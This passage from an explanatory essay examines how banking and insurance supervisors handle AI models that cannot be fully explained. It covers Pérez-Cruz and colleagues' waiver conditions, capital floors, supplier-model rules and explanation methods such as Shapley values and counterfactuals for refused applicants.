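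Such guidance includes a general requirement that a bank be able to explain how a model arrived at an outcome. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think that a strict reading may be too demanding for deep neural networks, because nobody can conclusively attribute their outputs to combinations of inputs. They also note an irony in guidance that sets stricter requirements for riskier models. A lack of explainability makes a model riskier, so banks have to explain the most about the models that are hardest to explain.

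They suggest that supervisors could require banks to use inherently explainable models for important decisions, or at least "sufficiently informative" explanation methods. A bank might need several methods to explain a complex model. It should also have to justify choosing a complex model over a simple one by comparing their performance in a range of scenarios. This requirement resembles the weaker of Rudin's two proposals.

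Their most far-reaching suggestion is a waiver for some models that don't fully meet the standard. They attach several conditions:

- The model performs unambiguously and significantly better than simpler ones.
- It falls only a limited way short of the standard, taking into account how risky its use is.
- The bank, and preferably outsiders too, frequently test whether the model gives stable and repeatable outputs, and the bank monitors those outputs over time.
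- Stricter data management and human oversight compensate for the missing explanation.
- Automatic "circuit breakers" can stop the model in extreme or unexpected situations, and where the stakes are high the bank is ready to stop using it as soon as a flaw appears.

These safeguards would protect the bank and its depositors better than they would protect a refused applicant. A model that wrongly refuses everyone from one postcode would pass a repeatability test, because it refuses them every time, and it would not trip a circuit breaker designed for market crashes. Monitoring could reveal the pattern if someone compared refusal rates by postcode, which no applicant could do from her own refusal letter. Human oversight could also help, but only if the reviewers had the information to recognise a mistake.

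A safeguard can sometimes replace an explanation. Banks use models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses, and a faulty model can make this amount too small. The international Basel III rules limit the damage with a floor. In simplified terms, if the standard method would require £100 million, a bank's own models can't bring this below £72.5 million. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a higher floor for opaque models, or allowing them only for certain types of loan. At a floor of 80%, the bank would have to hold at least £80 million, however badly the model failed. Supervisors can therefore limit the loss without understanding the model. A floor can't protect a borrower in the same way, because a partly correct decision is of no use to her.

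### If a firm can't explain its model

Other supervisors think firms shouldn't use models they don't understand. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, whose model management standards Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also reviewed, bars firms from considering an outside supplier's model fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. This rule could exclude many systems. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, half of responding firms only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers.

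American guidance from 2011 and Japanese principles from 2021 were more lenient about suppliers' models. The American guidance let banks rely more on benchmarking and sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and watching the output. The Japanese principles let banks validate a model with the best information they could get, if necessary. Sensitivity analysis produces evidence about which factors matter, so a bank that does it thoroughly can answer part of an applicant's question even if the supplier keeps the model secret.

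The International Association of Insurance Supervisors takes a position between these two. In guidance from 2025 that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, it suggests that insurers could use only simple, explainable systems, or use complex ones only to test and refine traditional models. Insurers could also deploy a complex system with a tool such as LIME or Shapley values, but should consider a simpler model if the risks are high or the tools are inadequate. For highly complex systems that nobody can explain well enough, the association also accepts guardrails and human oversight.

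One of the association's examples shows how little such a tool might tell a customer. An insurer tells her that her driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, the type of vehicle 30% and her location 20%. She can't tell from this whether her driving history raised or lowered the premium, or who the insurer was comparing her with. If she had a clean record, the 40% might be a discount. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention that counterfactuals may suit ordinary customers better. For example, a bank could tell someone that it would have approved her mortgage if her average debt had been 15% lower.

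A ban on unexplained models could exclude many models or few, depending on which explanation it requires. A firm that had to *fully understand* its model could hardly use a large neural network at all. Colorado's August draft and the CFPB's withdrawn circular also rule out models that a firm can't explain, but they require only accurate principal reasons. Under such a rule, a bank could keep an opaque model if it had a reliable way to find and check those reasons.

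The two approaches can also apply to the same bank at once. A supervisor can grant a waiver from its own guidance on model risk, but not from the law that entitles a borrower to reasons. An American bank with a well-tested and closely monitored model would still have to give each refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal.
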